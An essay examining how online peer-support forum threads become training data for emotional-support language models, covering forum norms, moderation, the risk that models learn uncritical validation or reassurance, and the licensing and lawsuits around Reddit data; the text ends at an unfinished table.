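# Online peer-support forums as training data for emotional support models

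## What peer-support forums are and how their threads become training examples

A peer-support forum is an online community where people with similar difficulties answer one another's posts, mostly without professional training. Members write when they like, often under a pseudonym, and read the answers later. Research on whether this helps them is mixed. *Impacts of using peer online forums in mental health* cites studies that found less depression, fewer suicidal thoughts and less isolation among users, and others that found more suicidal ideation, lower mood and worse eating patterns.

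Developers also use the replies to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models answer people in distress directly, and others help a human volunteer word an answer. Both learn from how strangers on a forum comfort each other. The question here is whether they also learn to accept whatever users say about themselves.

### The parts of a thread

A thread starts when someone, the seeker, posts a description of distress or a request for support. Other members, the peer supporters, reply. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) describes peer supporters as well-intentioned but untrained, and typically unaware of best practice in therapy.

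A thread's other contents depend on the platform. Reddit is a general discussion site with thousands of topic communities, called subreddits, several dozen of which deal with mental health. Members can reply to replies, so the comments form a tree, and any member can vote a comment up or down. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. On TalkLife, a platform built for peer support, the seeker can "like" a reply. Reddit's score combines the votes of all readers who voted, and the site doesn't publish the seeker's vote separately.

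Exchanges are short. De Choudhury and De, in *Mental Health Discourse on reddit* (2014), collected posts from eight mental-health subreddits over seven weeks at the end of 2013. The average post had 96 words and drew about five comments; the average comment had 27 words, and half had 16 or fewer. Comments arrived fastest about three hours after the post. Some 29% of the users had written both a post and a comment, so "seeker" and "peer supporter" are roles that one person can hold in the same week. Reddit also allows throwaway accounts, which people open to say something once and then abandon. (These figures are old, and anyone working with a recent copy of Reddit should measure again.)

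*Engagement Patterns of Peer-to-Peer Interactions on Mental Health Platforms* (Sharma, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) found that TalkLife users were more likely to stay on the platform if they had back-and-forth exchanges, in which the seeker writes back to someone who replied. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) compared comments that seekers responded to with comments they didn't. Among ordinary peers, the comments that got a response used relatively more "you" and question words, and the others used more "I" and "we". Both findings are correlations, but the second is a reason for some caution about shared-experience replies ("I have been there too"), which rely on "I".

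Sharma and colleagues' 2020 research corpus contains 6.4 million TalkLife threads with 18 million post-reply pairs, and 1.6 million threads with 8 million pairs from 55 mental-health subreddits. On average, threads have just under three replies on TalkLife and five on Reddit.

The TalkLife figure overstates what a builder can use, because people also treat the platform as ordinary social media. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, used a later copy that ran to June 2020 and held 10.9 million seeker posts, 26.9 million replies and 642,000 users. To filter out posts such as Mother's Day greetings, they labelled about 3,000 posts by hand for whether the seeker was talking about a mental-health issue. They trained a classifier on those labels, which was right about 85% of the time, and ran it on the whole dataset.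 This left 1.48 million seeker posts, roughly one in seven.

### From thread to training example

In an invented thread, a seeker writes, "I slept through my sister's birthday dinner. I ruin everything for my family." Three people reply. One writes, "I have been there too. I missed my dad's retirement party last winter and hated myself for weeks," and gets a score of 14. Another writes, "That sounds like a miserable evening. One missed dinner isn't everything, though. What did your sister say?" and gets 3. The last writes, "Set an alarm next time," and gets −2. The seeker answers only the person who asked about the sister.

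The simplest use of this thread is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. The builder pairs the post with one reply and discards the others. Training then shows the model the post and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that each successive word of the reply becomes a little more probable. Every word counts as correct. Nothing in the procedure marks which sentence did the seeker good, or checks whether any of it is true. (A model that learns to write "I missed my dad's retirement party" has no dad.)

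A preference pair consists of two replies to the same post, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains on such pairs. It starts from a model, often one that has just been through SFT, and keeps a frozen copy for comparison. For each pair, training makes the chosen reply more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the frozen copy. The model therefore learns mostly from the differences between the two replies.

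The invented thread can yield quite different lessons:

| Training example | How the builder selects | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | Highest score | "I have been there too..." |
| Preference pair | Higher score against lower | "I have been there too..." over "Set an alarm next time" |
| Preference pair | Reply the seeker answered against one the seeker ignored | "That sounds like a miserable evening..." over "I have been there too..." |

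In the pair based on score, the preferred reply is warm and the other is brusque. Neither addresses the claim that the seeker ruins everything, so a model can't learn from this pair how to respond to it. It can learn something about that from the pair based on the seeker's answer, where the preferred reply sympathises and then gently disagrees.

Training pipelines discard much of the forum text and sometimes add text written by a model. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 310,000 post-comment pairs from r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit for people in crisis, and used scores to select 42,503 SFT examples and 4,390 preference pairs. In some of those preference pairs, the rejected reply came from the project's own partly trained model. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 4,455 Reddit posts. For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 summarised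 the comments into a single chosen reply and wrote a deliberately poor reply to serve as the rejected one. The advice in the chosen replies comes from forum members, but GPT-4.1 worded both replies in every pair. A model described as "trained on Reddit" may therefore have learned from replies that Reddit users didn't write.

### Validation, endorsement and two kinds of self-description

A self-description is what a seeker says about their own character, conduct, condition or situation. It is self-critical if it puts the seeker in a bad light, as in "I ruin everything for my family". A reply can offer emotional validation or endorsement, which everyday talk of "being supportive" often fails to distinguish. Emotional validation means telling someone that their feelings are understandable ("anyone would feel low after that"), and it doesn't require agreeing with their beliefs or conduct. Endorsement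 means agreeing that a belief, judgement or action is right. Endorsing the self-description above would mean writing "yes, you probably do let them down", which few people would write to a stranger in distress. A kind reply to a self-critical description therefore usually disputes what the seeker said.

Suppose another seeker writes, "I called my flatmate a leech in front of her friends. I did nothing wrong, she'd had it coming for months." This description clears the seeker of fault. A reply can still validate the seeker's feelings, since months of somebody else's unpaid bills would wear most people down. But the comforting reply is "you did nothing wrong, get her out of there", which endorses one side's account of a quarrel. Unlike in the birthday dinner example, the kind reply here is also the one that agrees with the seeker.

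This is why a model's average agreeableness would be a poor guide. If a model learned to make the seeker feel better, it would dispute self-critical descriptions and accept self-justifying ones. These two errors would partly cancel in the average.

The fault at issue is uncritical validation: endorsing a self-description whether or not the facts given support it. The last clause does a lot of work. The flatmate may really have behaved outrageously, and a reply that sides with the seeker after reading a full account of it is not uncritical. One reply read alone seldom settles which kind it is. A better check is to change the facts in the post and see whether the reply changes with them. (A model that tells every seeker "you don't ruin anything", whatever they report, also ignores the facts. That is a fault too, but a different one, since the model is then rejecting what the user said.)

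### Why builders want forum replies

The obvious reason to train on forum threads is that they are plentiful. Kim and colleagues note that expert annotations in mental health are expensive, sensitive and hard to scale, while synthetic labels may miss how real community members judge a supportive reply. Forums offer millions of replies, mostly from people who know the difficulty first-hand, to posts that people wrote while in distress.

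Many replies also have reactions, such as a score, a like or a response from the person seeking support, which developers can use to build preference pairs without paying raters. These reactions can be sparse, though. In De Choudhury and De's 2013 data, the average comment had 2.4 upvotes.

Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work which found that almost 35% of posts on health-related subreddits get no answer, which also points to a need for more support. Their own dataset excludes those posts because they kept only threads with at least three comments.

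Forum data were once a minority choice for training emotional-support models. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies of emotional-support systems from 2020 to May 2024 and examines the ten most cited that used older, task-specific models. Seven of the ten used EmpatheticDialogues, a public set of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, as training data. Two used data from online communities, one from TalkLife and the other from a forum for pregnant women.

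The remaining study, *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), introduced ESConv, the usual alternative to forum data for emotional support. Crowdworkers played the seekers and supporters, and only the 425 of 5,449 applicants who passed a training course could act as supporters. ESConv contains 1,053 dialogues that average 29.8 utterances, while a forum exchange typically has one post and one reply, or a few turns at most. A supporter with fourteen turns can find out what the flatmate actually did before taking a view, whereas a forum reply, once a dataset builder has cut it from its thread, responds to the self-description as it stands.

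ESConv is not a neutral test for the question about acceptance, though, because its supporters chose from a list of strategies that had no entry for disagreeing with the seeker. Liu and colleagues took the list from a counselling textbook but left out the skill called challenging, which means pointing out discrepancies or irrational beliefs that the seeker does not see or will not change. They omitted it, probably wisely, because they judged it too difficult for an average person without professional experience.

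### Why the answer is not obvious

It is reasonable to expect forum data to teach acceptance. Support communities often have rules against judging people. They also develop their own ways of writing, and in *Mental Health Support and its Relationship to Linguistic Accommodation in Online Communities*, Sharma and De Choudhury (2018) note that members who conform to them gain social approval. If votes follow approval, selecting posts by score favors those that conform. Kim and colleagues, who did select by score, warn that upvotes may reflect visibility, popularity or "what feels good to bystanders" more than what helps the person in distress.

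Forum replies may be less warm than their reputation suggests. In one study, crowdworkers rated replies to Reddit posts from 1 to 5 on whether they showed empathy by acknowledging the post. In the first round of ratings, the original Reddit comments averaged 2.9, and replies from GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model with no extra training for this task, averaged 4.3. Empathy in this sense is closer to validation than to endorsement, so the gap does not show whether the commenters or the model would agree more readily with a poster who says "I did nothing wrong". But it raises the possibility that training on forum replies would make a model less effusive.

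On this measure, the model that Kim and colleagues trained on the community's votes averaged 4.4, far above the Reddit comments and level with GPT-5-nano. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and fairly light fine-tuning may well have left the style of its replies mostly unchanged. A model's replies can therefore differ from what forum members write, so a builder has to examine both.

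## Choosing a forum by its norms

A developer can copy only the replies that someone wrote and nobody removed. What people write and what gets removed both depend on the forum's norms, which are its members' shared expectations of a good reply. Written rules state some of these norms, and moderators, usually volunteers, enforce them. Other members react to replies, and over time some people stay to answer more seekers while others leave. All of this shapes the data before a developer downloads it, and the training examples don't show which replies are missing.

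### Written rules

Communities differ a good deal in what they forbid. r/depression had more than 1.04 million subscribers in August 2024. Marais paraphrases its moderators' twelve rules in *An empirical content analysis of posts made to the r/depression subreddit*. Five of them cover how members may reply to someone seeking support. The sample replies below are invented.

| Rule on r/depression | A reply that would break it |
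|---|---|
| Show empathy, with no "tough love" and no debate | "Stop feeling sorry for yourself and get a job." |
| Post nothing patronising, including "it gets better" | "Hang in there, this will pass!" |
| Don't post success stories that put you above others | "I beat this in a year. You just have to want it." |
| Don't diagnose, give clinical advice, or argue for or against treatments and self-help strategies | "That's bipolar disorder, not depression." |
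| Don't validate self-destructive intent or share methods of self-harm | Any reply that agrees the seeker should come to harm |

None of these rules requires members to agree with the seeker. They exclude cheerfulness as well as scolding, and the last one explicitly limits endorsement. The rule on diagnosis also discourages endorsement, because members shouldn't confirm the diagnosis when a seeker writes "I'm sure I'm bipolar."

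The ban on debate has the opposite effect. Suppose the seeker who called a flatmate a leech had posted there. Moderators might remove the post as off topic, since posts must ask for support with depression. If they kept it, they would probably allow a gentle question about what the flatmate had done but remove a reply calling the insult cruel. Training data from the forum would then contain few replies that contradict a self-justifying description, even if many readers silently disagreed with it.

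Rules also affect how members give advice. In interviews for *Understanding Moderation in Online Mental Health Communities*, Saha, Ernala and colleagues learned that moderators of some Reddit communities remove suggestions about drugs but encourage members to share what worked for them. ShareWell, which runs peer-support groups over video, warns members against presenting an opinion as the "right" or "best" solution and recommends listening, validating and telling one's own story. Under rules like these, "this helped me" is one of the few ways left to give practical help, so shared-experience replies contain advice as well as sympathy. A builder who deletes every first-person story because a model has no such history to report may lose much of the advice too.

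A community can also develop norms that nobody wrote down. One moderator told Saha and colleagues that they had founded their subreddit for people to analyse everyday situations and work out solutions. Members began posting about their troubles instead, others responded mostly with empathy, and the subreddit became a support group.

### Removal by moderators

The interviews took place in spring 2017, with 19 moderators of mental-health subreddits. They removed insults, advertising, irrelevant material and anything else that broke their community's rules. Most communities also took down posts about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, because of what such posts might do to other readers. Some moderators then wrote to the seeker privately, so the reply a builder would perhaps most like to study never appears in public. Others directed people to r/SuicideWatch, which Blue (2018), in *Males Find Specialized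 Support on SuicideWatch Subreddit*, describes as a regulated space for anonymous emotional support. Removal in one forum therefore concentrates the crisis posts in another. (Kim and colleagues' LLUMI learned from that concentrated kind of post.)

A forum's written rules are a good guide to its data only to the extent that they are enforced. In 2017, r/depression had eleven moderators and about 178,000 members. In August 2024, Marais again found eleven moderators, but nearly six times as many subscribers. Subscriber counts overstate the moderators' workload, since many subscribers never post and some communities automatically filter out spam and rule-breaking posts. Even so, in spring 2023, members started about 214 threads a day on r/depression, each of which could attract comments.

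Few of these moderators had clinical training. Saha and colleagues found one community with an expert on its team, a doctoral student in psychotherapy who was active about once every four months. Another community invited clinicians for question-and-answer sessions. Some moderators thought experts were unnecessary because their members share experience and don't give medical advice.

Charities can supervise their forums more closely. Trained staff review each post on Side by Side, the peer-support site of the British charity Mind, according to Mind's *Understanding moderation on Side by Side*. Under Mind's *Full community guidelines*, they hide graphic details of abuse and direct quotes of abusive statements. This protects readers, but it can also remove the facts needed to judge the seeker's account. If a post now contains only "my brother said something to me", a first reply that takes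 the seeker's side looks uncritical, but its writer may have read the brother's words before a moderator hid them.

### Reactions, and who stays to reply

Members can enforce a norm without deleting anything. Marais describes Reddit votes as a way to signal that a post or comment is relevant and contributes to the subreddit, and a comment's score influences its visibility. A blunt reply with a score of −2 remains in the data, but fewer people see it, and the score gives its writer a hint about what the community wants. On r/depression, members can also report replies that break the rules.

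In *Participant behavior and community response in online mental health communities*, Morini, Sansoni and colleagues (2024) found that receiving comments and reactions made people more likely to take part again. They analysed five years of activity in 67 mental-health subreddits, with 3.4 million posts, 24 million comments and about 2.4 million users, using causal-inference methods to try to separate the effect of a response from existing differences between users. Marais cites a 2021 study by Chen and Xu, who found that people who experience support and empathy in these communities tend to offer them to others. Together these findings suggest that seekers who received the forum's usual kind of reply and liked it become the peer supporters who write the next ones, while those who wanted an argument or a plan go elsewhere.

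People who have recovered may also be scarce. They have less reason to visit, and a rule such as r/depression's limit on success stories restricts what they can post. If they are scarce, a model trained on the forum learns mostly from people who are still struggling. That helps it recognise distress, but probably helps less with describing how people recover.

It also matters whether a community uses a forum or a group chat. Li (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support*, compared 20 forum-based and 20 chat-based mental-health communities in China, using more than 182,000 messages. The forums had more emotional support and information, while the chat groups had more companionship, meaning people enjoying each other's company for its own sake. The chats would therefore provide fewer useful examples for a model meant to answer posts about distress.

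### Why members validate one another

Many people come to peer-support forums because they can't talk about their illness anywhere else. In *Social Connection and Online Engagement*, Smith-Merry, Goggin and colleagues (2019) report interviews with 17 users of forums run by the Australian organisation SANE. One had lost friends after they found out about the diagnosis. People at another user's former workplace had said that the user should have been sacked. Users in country towns described hiding their condition from neighbours and having nobody nearby to discuss it with. For someone in that position, a reply of "I have been there too" is evidence that at least one other person knows about their illness and hasn't walked away.

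A hostile reply can undo this quickly. Saha and colleagues cite experiments in which people got no benefit from disclosing something personal if the listener reacted negatively, or even neutrally. They also cite their own earlier finding that exposure to hateful content raised stress among members of online communities, which would include people who only read the thread. On this evidence, the brusque reply to the seeker who missed a birthday dinner, "set an alarm next time", could do harm even though it isn't abusive.

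People also show solidarity outside support forums. *Create Solidarity Networks* (Redondo-Sama, Morlà-Folch and colleagues, 2021) examined 470 posts that touched on mental health in ten subreddits about gender and education. People described their own experiences in 216 of the posts, and 79 of those 216 were responses to someone else's post.

All of this is good evidence for emotional validation but much weaker evidence for endorsement, because SANE's users said they had lacked somebody who understood and didn't recoil. But the interviewees were volunteers and regular users, so people whom the forums had let down were less likely to be among them.

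### When comfort feeds the problem: r/OCD

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts, images or impulses that keep returning, and compulsions, which are repeated acts or mental rituals meant to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. Suppose a seeker writes, "I felt a bump on the drive home. What if I hit a cyclist? I must be a monster." The obvious kind reply is "You'd have known. You're a good person." The seeker feels better for an hour, then starts to wonder whether they described the bump accurately, and asks again. The reassurance reinforces the obsession and prompts more asking.

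The usual advice about self-critical descriptions fails on r/OCD, where a reply disputing "I must be a monster" may be accurate and still do harm. The same reply would be kind and correct on another forum.

Sun, Pittenger and Ching (2025), in *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum*, studied what members of r/OCD write to each other. The subreddit had about 180,000 users and between 100 and 200 new posts a day. Sun downloaded posts and comments by hand and coded one day's worth from August 2023, 132 posts and 739 comments. Ching, a clinical psychologist, regularly reviewed the coding. They stopped at one day because no new ideas had appeared after the first 110 posts. Having dropped the codes that occurred fewer than ten times, they grouped the remaining 38 into four themes, and a post or comment could belong to more than one:

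| Theme | Posts and comments |
|---|---|
| Connecting with peers who have similar OCD themes | 512 |
| Coping with symptoms | 280 |
| Sharing treatment experiences and advice | 118 |
| Validating OCD symptoms | 69 |

In the smallest theme, seekers described a fear or habit and asked whether it was OCD. Members usually said it was, and often added a similar experience of their own. Very few suggested that the symptom was normal or pointed to another diagnosis. Members were endorsing a self-description, often after reading only a few lines. This isn't necessarily wrong, since many of the people asking already had a diagnosis or knew the condition well. But some people obsessively doubt that they have OCD, and the confirmation gives them more of the reassurance they keep seeking.

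Members also frequently told seekers that their fears wouldn't come true. Some who did so seemed well informed and had linked to good clinical resources in the same discussion, so Sun and colleagues suspect that they didn't realise they were giving reassurance. Others recommended avoiding whatever triggered the fear, which also strengthens it. Yet the forum contains the better kind of answer as well. Members commonly advised seekers to recognise a thought as a symptom, to resist the compulsion and to expose themselves to the fear, all of which fits clinical practice. (Even "that's just your OCD" can go either way, since a seeker may be asking precisely in order to hear it.)

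Sun and colleagues couldn't estimate how much of the forum is reassurance. They chose not to code reassurance-seeking directly, because a single post doesn't show whether its writer wants reassurance, company or both. They also couldn't measure how much good or harm the replies did.

As of December 2024, r/OCD's guideline on reassurance explained that seeking it is counterproductive, but opened with the words "some reassurance is allowed". Sun and colleagues criticise the moderators for condoning the behaviour, though a total ban would be hard to enforce. One of the six moderators, a licensed therapist, sometimes removed a reassuring comment and explained why, but most stayed up because there were too many. A builder who collects data from r/OCD therefore gets the reassurance along with the good advice, in the same friendly tone and sometimes from the same person.

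A better reply to the invented driver would be something like "That sounds frightening. I won't tell you whether you hit anyone, because you'd need to hear it again tonight." This validates the driver's fear without answering the question. A builder would have to search for such replies deliberately, because a filter for warmth would also pass the harmful reply.

### BlueBoard, a board with professional oversight

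BlueBoard was an Australian message board for people with depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety and related problems. A university research institute ran it with government funding. Its moderators were trained people with experience of mental illness, and an experienced clinical psychologist oversaw them. The moderators enforced the rules but did not join in as members. The rules prohibited identifying details and explicit references to suicide, self-injury or harm to others, and moderators could cut the offending part of a post and leave the rest.

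Griffiths, Reynolds and Vassallo (2015), in *An Online, Moderated Peer-to-Peer Support Bulletin Board for Depression*, examined what members wrote about the board. They took all 3,645 posts from three months of 2011 and discarded 1,928, including duplicates, spam and messages from moderators. A model trained on the unfiltered posts would have been trained partly on moderation notices. Of the remaining 1,717 posts, 586 mentioned an advantage or disadvantage of the board, and 453 of those were favourable.

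Members valued shared understanding and the absence of judgement, much as SANE's users did. But some also said that a reply had changed their thinking. One had realised that opening up to somebody wasn't weak, and another admitted that they hadn't seen it that way and the other person might be right. People on a gentle, closely supervised board could evidently question how others described themselves and be thanked for it.

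Complaints about rules and moderation appeared in 42 posts. Some members wanted to talk about suicide and resented having their words cut, and some got around the rule by hinting at dark thoughts. Because explicit statements of risk are missing, a model trained on such a board would learn from hints and the cautious replies to them, but would have few examples of how to respond when a user states the danger outright. Very few members complained of hostile exchanges, which may reflect the rules, though Griffiths and colleagues point out that the posts would underrepresent dissatisfied members who had left.

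They also cite a randomised trial in which an online support group reduced depressive symptoms more than a control activity did over six months. In research by the same team, however, participants' sense of being supported rose about as much in the control condition as in the support group. A model can copy only the group's text, and nobody yet knows which part of belonging to such a group helps, so the trial doesn't show that supportive wording from a model would have the same effect.

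### Communities whose norms can sustain harm

Warm replies can do harm in forums where members regard a dangerous behaviour as a way to cope. If a seeker describes the behaviour as the one thing that keeps them going, a reply that agrees may be harmful even if it is affectionate and well meant. Smith-Merry and colleagues note that earlier researchers worried most about unmoderated forums and about forums on eating disorders or suicide where members discuss techniques for harm. In a community organised around disordered eating, members may show solidarity by supporting each other's efforts to recover or by helping each other continue the behaviour.

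Both attitudes can exist in one forum. The University of Georgia's *People engaging in self-harm find support on Reddit* describes Amanda Giordano and colleagues' study of 400 posts from r/selfharm. More posters presented self-harm as a problem than as a solution, but posts whose writers intended to stop were about as common as posts whose writers didn't. How a poster saw self-harm was correlated with whether they intended to stop. The most common reason for posting, in 35.5% of cases, was to share a bad experience, such as a misunderstanding with a relative.

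Those results cover only posts, so a builder would need to read the replies to find out whether they encouraged people to stop. Giordano worries that people who feel supported online may not look for help offline.

Communities at the far end treat suicide as a personal choice to respect. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that one of the most popular had until recently been on Reddit. A classifier that scores only empathy could rate its members as supportive. Old copies of Reddit may still contain such communities after their removal from the site, so a builder should check the list of subreddits in any archive by hand and leave them out.

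### Questions to ask before using a forum

Reddit as a whole has no norm that a builder could adopt or reject. On r/AmItheAsshole, whose verdicts researchers also use to test AI assistants, people describe a conflict and invite strangers to decide who was at fault. The remark about the flatmate would get a judgement there, and quite possibly an unfavourable one. Before using any particular community, a builder should find answers to the following:

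1. **What rules applied when members wrote these replies?** Moderators revise them, and a dataset that covers ten years may span several versions. Today's page isn't enough, so it is worth looking for archived copies and storing the wording, with dates, next to the data.
2. **What did moderators remove, and what did they miss?** They are the people to ask. Saha and colleagues got further with the shared mailbox that reaches a subreddit's whole team than with messages to individuals, although only 34 of the 106 moderators they contacted replied at all.
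3. **Does comfort help people with this condition?** A clinician who treats it should read a sample of whole threads and mark the replies they would not want a patient to receive. Somebody without that training would probably pass most of the reassurance on r/OCD.
4. **What do members count as getting better?** Giordano's team coded whether posters saw self-harm as a problem or a solution and whether they intended to stop. The same two questions, put to the replies, would give a builder a rough measure of which way a community pushes.
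5. **May members disagree with a seeker?** If the rules prohibit debate, a lack of disagreement in the data doesn't mean that readers agreed. The builder will need another source of replies that question a self-justifying description kindly.
6. **Will the model know which forum's norms apply?** Some datasets pool many subreddits, as Sharma and colleagues' does. Keeping the subreddit's name with each example lets a builder separate them again later, but users don't announce which forum they would have posted in. A model for the general public will have users with OCD, whether or not r/OCD was in its training data.

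## Obtaining the data: licences, archives and consent

A builder can license a forum's threads from the platform, collect posts through the platform's API, or download an archive that someone else made. Large AI companies sign commercial agreements, though Reddit has alleged in lawsuits that some take the text without one. These routes differ in cost, in legal risk and in which replies they include. Whichever route they use, builders don't normally ask the people who wrote the posts for permission.

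### A licence from the platform

Sharma and colleagues obtained their TalkLife threads under a licence and with the platform's consent. They removed user and platform identifiers, and their university's ethics board approved the study. This is the tidiest arrangement legally, because the platform knows what the researchers intend and can refuse. But the consent they report came from the company, and TalkLife's terms determine what the people seeking support had agreed to.

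### Reddit's programming interface

An application programming interface (API) lets a program request posts and comments with their scores and dates. *REDDITESS* (Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues, 2025) collected comments from mental-health subreddits this way and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on them.

Before April 2023, Reddit's API terms did not mention machine learning. The new terms, quoted by The Decoder, ruled out training a model on members' content "without the express permission of rightsholders", presumably the members who wrote it. Reddit also announced that it would charge companies for access. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that access would remain free for researchers (Fortune, 2023). The same changes limited access to "mature content", which could leave gaps in data on subjects such as sexual abuse.

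Free access to data for research does not by itself include permission to train a model on it. Alghamdi and colleagues write that Reddit's terms allow research on public data, which may well be right for analysis. But the 2023 wording of those terms treated training as a separate use, and they do not mention permission from the commenters in their ethical statement. Anyone starting now should read the current terms and keep a dated copy.

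Reddit published its first Public Content Policy in May 2024. According to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024), companies must negotiate paid access and agree not to archive deleted content or identify users for background checks. Reddit for Researchers is a separate programme for academics. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, is helping to build it, and its *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes the programme as limited to non-commercial use. A later OpenMined update, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, reports "dozens" of researchers, some of whom study how people share health information. A start-up with a support app would need a commercial agreement, and a university team that hopes to turn its model into a product should raise that before it collects any data.

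### Archives

Pushshift is a bulk collection of Reddit posts and comments that researchers have used for years. Chandra and colleagues took their threads from 2011 to 2021 from it. Using an archive saves months of collecting, but having an old copy doesn't mean a new use of it is allowed.

An archive contains whatever was online when someone copied it, including posts that seekers later deleted. Chandra and colleagues dropped posts that the archive marked as deleted or removed, but a builder can catch later deletions only by checking each post against the live site.

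Excluding deleted replies from the training data is right, but it also affects what a model learns about accepting people's descriptions of themselves. Someone whose blunt reply falls to a score of −2 may delete it out of embarrassment, and a moderator may remove another for breaking the rule against debate. The remaining replies probably include fewer that question the person seeking support. A builder could estimate the effect by comparing an early copy of a subreddit with the version now online, although that means reading replies people chose to delete.

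Other archives do not release whole threads. Queensland University of Technology maintains AusReddit, which Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit* describes as containing 6.7 million posts and more than 131 million comments from 593 Australian subreddits. Researchers elsewhere can search aggregate data derived from it, which might show how often a phrase occurs but can't be used to train a model to reply.

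### What Google and OpenAI license

Google signed an agreement with Reddit in 2024 that lets it train models on members' discussions, reportedly for $60 million a year. By July 2026 the agreement was close to expiring and the companies were negotiating a renewal. Exame's *Reddit avalia bloquear IA do Google, e ações despencam 9%* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit was considering cutting off Google's access because AI summaries in search results were reducing clicks through to its site. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* added that neither this agreement nor a similar one with OpenAI had been cancelled, and that Huffman called both valuable.

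The reports give a price but no breakdown by subreddit. No published source appears to show how much mental-health material goes into training ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or any other general-purpose assistant, or how much remains after the companies filter it. Nobody outside those companies can therefore say whether an assistant's tendency to validate users comes from r/depression, from later training to produce responses that raters prefer, or from something else.

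The same uncertainty affects smaller projects. Developers usually measure the effect of forum data by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. If the starting model had already learned from Reddit, the comparison shows only the effect of adding more forum text.

### Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic

In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a California state court, accusing it of using bots to copy posts for training without permission. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, lists the claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (here, interference with Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. Reddit did not claim copyright infringement, but Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright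 claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

In September 2026 a judge largely rejected Anthropic's attempt to have Reddit's lawsuit dismissed. The contract, interference and unfair competition claims can go ahead, and Reddit may amend the other two, according to *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (National Law Review, 2026). The article attributes the ruling to a federal court, probably by mistake. The case had been back in state court since March, Anthropic objected by demurrer, which is a state procedure, and *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit* (Berg, 2026) mentions only "a San Francisco judge". No court has yet decided whether Anthropic is liable.

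The case matters to people with far smaller budgets than Anthropic's. AI companies have often defended copying as fair use, but Rijo points out that fair use is a defence to copyright claims, not contract claims. A builder who scrapes a forum in breach of its terms could lose in court even if copyright law permitted the copying.

Part of the dispute concerns deletion. Reddit argues that Anthropic's scraping interfered with Reddit's privacy promises to its users. The judge let this claim proceed, taking into account a statement generated by Claude that it didn't know whether Reddit data used in its training had been deleted. That statement is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct, since a chatbot can't search its own training data.

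Reddit has also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and several firms that collect web data. *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* (Weld, 2026) reports that a Manhattan judge mostly refused to dismiss the claims against one of these firms, SerpApi. Critics, including Techdirt in *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), see the litigation as an attempt to restrict access to public conversation and charge for it. *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports one data company's reply that the posts belong to Reddit's users and that Reddit unfairly restricts access to them. The courts are deciding whether Reddit can charge for the posts and set conditions on their use, and neither outcome would require anyone to ask support seekers for permission.

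### A post written for fellow sufferers

Reddit can point out that its members agreed to this use of their posts. Its User Agreement gives it the right to train AI models on members' content, in a clause quoted by Dr_Jeff (2026) in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, an entry on a site where volunteers annotate terms of service. The licence is perpetual and irrevocable under the version that took effect in July 2026, as quoted by Redact, which sells a tool for deleting old posts. In its Privacy Policy, Reddit also warns that posts may appear in a chatbot's answers, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

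Few people who posted probably expected their writing to become training data. The seeker who slept through a sister's birthday dinner was writing to people who might have felt the same way. Every post in Chandra and colleagues' dataset dates from 2021 or earlier, more than a year before Reddit's API terms mentioned machine learning.

The usual defence of using forum posts is that they are public. The writers use pseudonyms and know that strangers are reading, and a researcher who copies old posts doesn't interfere in anybody's life. Chandra and colleagues' ethics board classed their work as not involving human subjects on grounds like these and exempted it from review. Support models could also help people whose posts go unanswered, as many do on health forums.

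I think the defence works better for counting words than for training a model. A researcher who reports the average length of a comment takes nothing personal from anyone. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write like a particular peer supporter, and a company may then send that kind of reply to thousands of people. A peer supporter who described a humiliating episode to comfort one stranger might not want a product to learn from it. Posts also describe people who never joined the forum, such as sisters and flatmates. An ethics board's exemption settles only whether the rules on human subjects apply, not whether the writers would mind.

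Requiring consent from every member would in practice rule out a dataset of millions of replies, because messages to throwaway accounts go unread and some members have died. Those who answered would probably also differ from those who didn't.

Members' own views would help here, but neither Chandra and colleagues nor Alghamdi and colleagues report asking for them. Reddit consulted a group of moderators about its Public Content Policy, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, but moderators can't speak for people seeking support. Indirect evidence suggests caution. People open throwaway accounts to keep a confession separate from the rest of their lives, and users of SANE's Australian forums described hiding their condition from neighbours. This shows that they fear being recognised, but not how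 they would feel about a model learning from a post that nobody could trace to them. Some might be glad to have helped.

### What the safeguards miss

Each of the common safeguards leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | Example | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
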